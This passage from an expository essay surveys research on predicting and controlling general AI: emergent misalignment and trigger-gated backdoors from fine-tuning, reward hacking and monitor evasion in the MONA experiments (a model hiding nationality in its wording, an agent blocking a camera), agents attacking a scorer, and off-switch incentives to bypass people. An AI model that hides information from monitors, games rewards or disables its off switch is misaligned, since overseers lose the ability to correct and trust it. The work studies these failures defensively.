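Even the agent's scores can be misleading about its goal, because it can easily pick up a coin by accident on the way to the end of the level. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

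Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate team confirmed the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent look for them anywhere. Both fixes depend on someone suspecting that the coin's position matters, which is not hard in a game with one coin and one wall. But a general system learns from so much material that nobody can check every feature that happened to accompany the reward, and Langosco and colleagues warn that it may be very hard to predict which goals such a system will acquire.

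### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of extra training has changed language models' behaviour far outside the subject of that training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment that drew attention to this effect, run by Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had a security flaw, and nothing in it mentioned the flaws.

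The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of these questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It recommended enslaving humanity and advised a woman tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

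The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports two comparisons that help identify the cause. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on the same requests with secure code as the answers. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the model giving insecure code to people who had not asked for it, and not on the bad code alone. In a third experiment, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Afterwards it gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

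Betley described the discovery to Quanta Magazine as "a totally accidental finding". His team had been studying whether models can describe tendencies they picked up in training. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, which made them look more closely. Before publishing, they asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising", and hindsight cannot explain these ratings because the results were not yet public.

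Several groups soon found the same effect with other training data. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the results of training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set led to broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

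Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A score conveys much less information than a written example, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole new character. The researchers inferred that the model already contained some representation of bad character, which training had only strengthened.

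They found such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". When they increased it, the original GPT-4o gave malicious answers, and when they reduced it, the misaligned models mostly stopped doing so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four open models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They traced the features to passages about villains and domination in the kind of web text that such models first learn from.

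This explanation makes the result less mysterious, because much human writing connects one kind of bad conduct with others, and a model that learns to give harmful advice may become more like the sort of character who would give it. Developers can also look for the toxic feature, which Wang and colleagues found sometimes revealed misalignment before their ordinary tests did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Researchers now also study how to forecast such effects, for example in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026).

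Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists four major families of open models in which researchers have demonstrated it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a model's initial training text could protect it. The paper compared four models trained on different selections of text, one of which included extra material that encourages alignment. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of bad fine-tuning.

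Other results make the effect look fragile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models showed a clear effect, at 18%. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also seemed at first to find an almost immediate cure, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again.

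Some of the reported rates may also overstate the malice involved. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI systems in human terms, reports an experiment with two harmless sets of training data, one about aesthetic preferences and the other scatological. An automated judge classified 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after training on the first set and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the second. Some deliberately harmful data produced similar rates. A rate of 5% could therefore result from almost any unusual training, though this is a much weaker explanation for a rate of 40%.

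The disagreement is mostly about how often the effect occurs and how easily developers can prevent it. The effect is hard to predict because it depends on small details. A developer cannot tell from the content of training examples alone whether they will change the model's behavior elsewhere, because that also depends on the model's size, what else is in the data, how long the training lasts and even how long the answers are. She can find out by testing if she asks the right questions and the change does not depend on a hidden trigger.

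The examples so far are mostly artificial, since few developers would deliberately train a model to give bad advice. Ordinary training can have similar results if it accidentally rewards cheating. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to reward-hack on real coding tasks, but did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a later experiment in which models that learned to reward-hack in a company's real training environment did become broadly misaligned.

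### Does a system have one goal at all?

A model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time does not give them consistently. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said of the fine-tuned models that "they're not coherent". Goal-level prediction assumes that a system's choices tend towards the same outcome from one occasion to the next. If they do not, the system may have no goal to discover.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the failures of AI models are consistent. They divided a model's error into two parts:

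error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose two heating systems are each meant to keep a room at 20°C. The first always sets it to 23°C. Its average error is 3 degrees, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. The second sets it to 17°C on half of all days and to 23°C on the others. Its average setting is correct, so its bias is 0, and its variance is 9. Both have a total error of 9, but someone who knows the first system can predict tomorrow's setting. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

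The researchers gave several models the same tasks at least 30 times each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But when the researchers divided a model's answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was still clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Telling models to use more reasoning, however, made most of them slightly more coherent. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, but an agent in the real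 world often cannot take an action several times and use the average.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks had mostly learned to aim for the lowest point, but could not follow the procedure consistently over many steps.

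Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of human extinction would be less well supported, since it requires a machine that pursues its goal consistently through a long conflict. But predicting a system's behavior from its goals would also become less reliable, because knowing what a system usually aims at helps little when it does something else.

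Incoherence scores need careful interpretation. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 8 to 4, its total error falls from 16 to 5, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. A system can also have a goal and still make inconsistent errors, just as a weak chess player tries to win every game but loses in a different way each time. The measure captures how reliably a system reaches the target that the researchers set, which depends on its competence as well as its goal.

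Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their study. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models had been trained for the right objective. They expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing, because the models will then pursue it reliably. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a scorer. The models in the study also date from 2025, and later models stick to much longer tasks.

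In *Utility Engineering*, however, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that large language models have largely consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the influence of wording. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No consistent goal could produce these choices. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle for a quarter of all sets of three options, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

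The larger a model was, the better a single scale of utility described its choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) on this scale, and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the average for *x* is one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. Larger models also became more alike in what they preferred, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. This would help prediction, since people could learn something about a new model by studying an old one.

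A model can have consistent preferences that its developers did not intend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though nobody had designed it to do so. They add that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly, so asking it is not a reliable way to learn its goals. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their values had changed, but they tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

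Most of these choices were hypothetical. A model that had to reply "A" or "B" gave up nothing and did not have to carry out its choice. When Mazeika and colleagues let the models answer freely, the largest chose the outcome with the highest measured utility a little more than 60% of the time. This helps reconcile the two sets of results, because a model may rank outcomes very consistently in single answers and still fail to act on that ranking, especially over a long task. Someone who knows the ranking can predict what the model will say it prefers with more confidence than what it will bring about.

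### Side effects of a known goal

Even when we know a system's goal and the system pursues it reliably, we may not be able to predict the side effects, just as we can't predict whether the driver will have an accident on the way to the airport. Mazeika and colleagues recall an old example in which a family tells its robot to make dinner, and the robot finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat.

A system can have the relevant knowledge and not act on it. Modern language models have learned from their training text that people do not want to eat their pets, and many researchers concluded that this kind of mistake had become less of a worry. But the model that Betley and colleagues studied wrote code that it rated 15 out of 100 for security when they asked.

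Side effects can also involve the very thing the goal is about. In the medical example, the system's goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. Under the usual conditions B helps 60% of them and A helps 40%, so the system prescribes B. But patients of type 3 do badly with B and would have done well with A. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming someone if she would have been better off without it, so the best available policy harms one patient in five compared with A. No one could work out this figure from the two success rates alone, because they are compatible with anything from zero to 40%.

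The hospital could try to fix this by adding a rule that no patient may end up worse off than she would have been with the other treatment. But A would harm types 1 and 2 in this sense, and the system cannot tell the types apart, so it could not prescribe either treatment without risking a breach of the rule. The hospital would have to decide how many patients the system may harm to help a given number of others. A general system would face such choices in areas where nobody had thought to decide anything.

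## Keeping control without foreseeing each plan

A hospital that cannot foresee how a system will treat its patients, or be sure of the system's goal, may still be able to tell whether a finished answer is right, or how often the system will make a certain mistake. Several proposals for controlling general AI rely on predictions of this kind, and most of them make the system somewhat less useful.

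### Checking results

An answer is often much easier to check than to find. Few people could say at once which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 does. The difference is far larger in puzzles with many unknowns. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of answers. If it has 400 rules that each involve three of the unknowns, testing a proposed solution takes only 400 quick checks.

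Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, although nobody has proved it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of a stronger belief, the exponential time hypothesis. If the disproof is right, finding solutions is easier than experts had assumed, but it may still be harder than checking them.

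A good checker lets people use results from a system whose methods they could never have predicted. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof once someone has written the theorem as an exact formula, and the check works just as well when the proof uses an idea that no mathematician would have had.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, let alone the answers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.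 OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release. One wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven of them relevant, and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. So mathematicians have to rely on slow expert reading for more than half of the main results.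 In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already described research-level problems for which correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

Even a machine-checked proof establishes only its formal statement. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't affect the result. But anyone who trusted the written argument because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that no computer had checked. People still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the one they care about, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

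Most real-world plans have no checker of this kind. For a plan to reduce road deaths in a city, for example, nobody can write a formula for everything the city wants from its roads, and success depends on how drivers react. The only complete test is to carry out the plan. Unlike a false proof, which a mathematician can discard without harming anyone, a bad traffic plan harms people while the city is finding out that it is bad, and some of the harm may be permanent.

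Partial checks are common. Engineers can calculate whether a new bridge design will bear its load, however strange it looks, and chemists can test a drug in the laboratory before any patient takes it. They check only the properties they have thought of, so the drug may still have side effects that nobody tested for. An organisation that acted only on fully checked results would avoid many surprises, but it could not use most plans or, in the October release, 58% of the main theorems.

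### Proving bounds on a system's effects

Some researchers want to build a checker for actions in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions will affect its environment. A safety specification states a property the system must have. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be that the probability of a violation is at most some small number ε.

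In a simple case such as an automated insulin pump, the specification could be that the patient's blood sugar never falls dangerously low, and the world model would describe how insulin, meals and time affect it. Nobody has to foresee the pump's doses, because the proof covers every dose it might choose. But its makers must foresee everything that could affect the patient's blood sugar. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that includes all the future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. The model can leave out everything else.

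Critics object that the world model may be wrong. If the pump's makers forget that exercise lowers blood sugar, the proof will be valid and the patient may still collapse on a run. A short calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let δ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event in a single step. Over *T* steps these errors add up to at most *T*δ, so

real probability of a violation ≤ ε + *T*δ

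With ε at one in a million, δ at 0.01% and 100 steps, the limit is about 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure the verifier proved. To get a better guarantee, the makers would have to improve the model rather than the proof. They would also have to know δ for situations nobody has observed yet.

Yu (2026) surveys the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Planning adds to the problem because a planner looks for the actions that its model rates most highly, and some actions get a high rating only because the model is wrong about them. The planner therefore tends to choose actions that the model overrates, even if such actions are rare.

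Researchers have made some progress in measuring the errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and build from it a simpler symbolic one, which a verifier can analyse. The agents would refine both models as they gained experience. The paper cites work on learning world models whose simplification error can be measured, and other work that guaranteed safe improvements in an agent's behaviour. It presents the combination as a vision for the field, not a finished method.

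How much capability a system loses to verification depends on how well people understand its environment. A verifier that has to be cautious will reject some harmless actions, as Rice's theorem implies for programs in general. A pump with a few forbidden doses loses little this way, but a system that negotiates contracts would lose far more, since its world model would have to include the people it negotiates with.

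### Training only on plans that people can judge

When nobody can write a reliable world model, people may have to judge plans themselves. Their approval means little if training has taught the system plans that they cannot judge. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes preventing the system from learning such plans.

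Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each action by the reward it brings now plus all the rewards that follow:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the present step, the other *r*'s are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an early action corrupts a later evaluation, the higher reward at the end strengthens the early action too. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single one:

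*r*₁ + *A*₁

*A*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under a hypothetical scoring scheme, correct tests earn one point whether they are thorough or trivial, and the code then earns half a point against thorough tests or a full point against trivial ones. Ordinary training gives the thorough approach 1.5 points and the trivial one 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the tests earn one point either way, so the model has no incentive to make them trivial, even if the overseer has not noticed or thought of this way to cheat.

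Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received exactly the same feedback.

| Setting | What the system had to do | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests, then code that passes them | Wrote trivial tests and poor code | Got a lower measured score, but did better on hidden tests |
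| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it | Decided without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox, a simple grid game | Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the game when it sees this | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

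The researchers deliberately biased the loan data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model evaded it by describing the same finances differently depending on nationality. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same income and expenses left her very little to spare. The monitor almost never flagged anything. Many developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which can reveal a plan early if the model writes its real reasons.

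The monitor's penalty may not have caused the model to hide the information. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, describes a run in which the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still concealed it, perhaps because its earlier safety training had taught it not to discuss such things openly.

MONA works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on the outcome of the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model complete each task and used the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to the tone. For the same reason, the overseer cannot rely on a very accurate forecast of how people will rate the outcome, since a scheme that is going to fool them would score highly. The overseer has to understand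 why a step is useful, so MONA still requires enough foresight to judge whether a step is a good idea, but not to predict which steps the system will think of.

The best results also used unrealistically good overseers. In one version of Camera Dropbox, ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA never did, but the approval came from a perfect calculation of the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this calculation with simple models trained to approximate it. In his best run the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. He used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most of his figures come from single runs, so his results are weak evidence against MONA. They are also weak evidence that it is safe with an imperfect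 overseer, because an agent that fails most of the time has few chances to cheat.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, or a system could learn to describe a bad action so that it sounds good. Developers have to keep each step small enough for people to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

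Filan (2025), in an interview with the paper's co-author David Lindner, asked whether this method could produce AI that is smarter than people. In theory, a system trained this way can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the system will do at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, the system's behaviour would be the best possible.

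A system trained with MONA would probably not have played AlphaGo's move 37, because an overseer who relied on expert judgement would have discouraged it. MONA discourages brilliant plans that people do not understand just as it discourages harmful ones. Losing a brilliant plan matters little in Go, but in medicine it might mean missing a cure. The loss is easiest to accept where a hidden failure would be catastrophic, and hardest where the final result is easy to check, as with a formal proof.

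Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because they thought developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI later failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, which suggests this view may have been too optimistic.

### Narrow and non-agentic systems

People would need less foresight if nobody built a general planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could provide very broad abilities through many separate services. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third develop new services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. People could combine these services without creating an agent that pursues its own long-term plan.

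Each service would be easier to test than a general system, because its designers know what kind of work it will receive. But someone would still have to predict what the services would do together. Combined, bounded services can draw on as many domains as a general system, and they may achieve more than they could separately, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did. Drexler's proposal is therefore most convincing when people choose how to combine the services and the services do not assign work to one another.

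Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* accepts systems that are highly capable in one or two of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) but opposes building any that combine all three. He wants governments to enforce this partly by capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A regulator could apply these limits without predicting what a system would do. But the limits depend on computation being a good guide to capability, and it becomes a worse guide every year as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

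A system might also be general without being an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not try to change it. One part produces theories that could account for the available data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another system's actions when they seem too dangerous.

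The guardrail would average over theories instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose a theory with 90% probability implies that an action is harmless, while a rival theory with 10% probability implies a 30% chance of disaster. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action even though it is probably safe. This caution helps only if some reasonably probable theory predicts the danger. The paper is a research plan and does not report a finished system. It also leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, and someone who asks for a plan and carries out every step without understanding it supplies the agency herself.

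The most common objection to all these proposals is that general agents are more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be better even at seemingly passive tasks such as answering questions, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. A business that has to approve every action will also be slower than a competitor whose system acts alone. Vinge expected competition to favour unrestrained machines for much the same reason, and companies now sell agents widely.

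The objection is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't need to send email, but one that is meant to run a company can do little without acting across many domains. So a society could keep much of the scientific benefit of AI while giving up much of the labour savings. Any company or country that made this choice would have to trust the others to do the same, or accept that it might fall behind.

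### Making a system defer to people

If people build general agents, they will want to be able to switch them off. Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes to remove this reason by building machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would treat people's behaviour, including an attempt to switch it off, as evidence about what they want.

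*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses the idea with a simple game. A robot has a plan worth some amount *U* to a person. She knows *U*, but the robot does not. It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it continue or switch it off. Switching it off is worth 0 to her.

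Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If the robot waits, she will permit the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving its switch alone. In general, when the person always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is

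E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

But people make mistakes. The table is based on the same values of 10 and −20, and on the assumption that the person is equally likely to make the wrong decision whether the plan is good or bad.

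| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she is never wrong | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 98% sure its plan is good will bypass a person who is wrong one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and still find that a robot has less incentive to wait for a person when it is more confident or the person makes more mistakes. They do not think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

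The robot in the game tells the person about its plan, so she doesn't have to foresee it, only to know whether it is good. If she can't understand the plan, just as nobody in the eleventh century could have understood an air conditioner, her decision may be little better than a guess, and even a robot with serious doubts will gain almost nothing by asking her.

Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. If it is less sure than its evidence warrants, it will choose badly and do less for its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. Deference could therefore make a general system much less useful, because its range of actions is open-ended.

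Critics have focused on what happens as the robot learns. In the basic game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it expects to learn about what people want, their objections give it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to let them switch it off.

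The off switch is mainly for machines that have learned people's preferences wrongly, since a machine that has learned them correctly does not need much correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance picks the plan's value according to probabilities that both players know, but real designers might give the machine the wrong probabilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which a programming error of this kind removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. An error that makes the machine dangerous may thus also make it harder to switch off. This approach also requires developers to train a system to have the goal of satisfying people's preferences, and they cannot yet reliably confirm what goal a trained system has learned.

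### Forecasting behaviour statistically

An insurer can predict fairly accurately how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Developers would like to make similar forecasts about AI systems. But when tests turn up no failures, the failure count gives developers little information.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a way to get more information from the same tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so testers can measure the chance of an answer that is far too rare to appear in a few runs. Most prompts have a negligible chance of producing the harmful answer, but the highest chance found for any prompt rises in a regular way as testers try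 more prompts.

If the chance for the worst prompt is 10⁻ᵏ, their formula implies that *k* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The following invented figures use a factor of two thirds.

| Prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measurement |
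| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Someone who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could predict from the trend that wider use will bring out the behaviour. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, covering behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power. Anthropic reported that 86% of one set of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model needs another safeguard before release, though it would not be accurate enough for a nuclear power station.

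Other researchers forecast whether a model will succeed at a task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they demand, and used a model's past results to estimate its ability on each scale. They then predicted with about 88% accuracy whether large models such as GPT-4o would succeed at individual new tasks. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how often the model succeeds, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that succeeds at 80% of the tasks.

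Unlike the other proposals, forecasting does not reduce the system's abilities. It does not constrain the system either, so it helps only if someone is prepared to delay or restrict a release because of a forecast. Testers must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure. They could have used forecasting to estimate how often a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but they would have had no reason to measure how often agents recruit one another to attack a scorer until someone had thought of that possibility.

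The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the tests. But a criminal who wants dangerous advice keeps rewording his question until one version works, and within an hour he may find a prompt that ordinary users would not have found in a million attempts. An AI system that searches for ways around its safeguards could do the same much faster.
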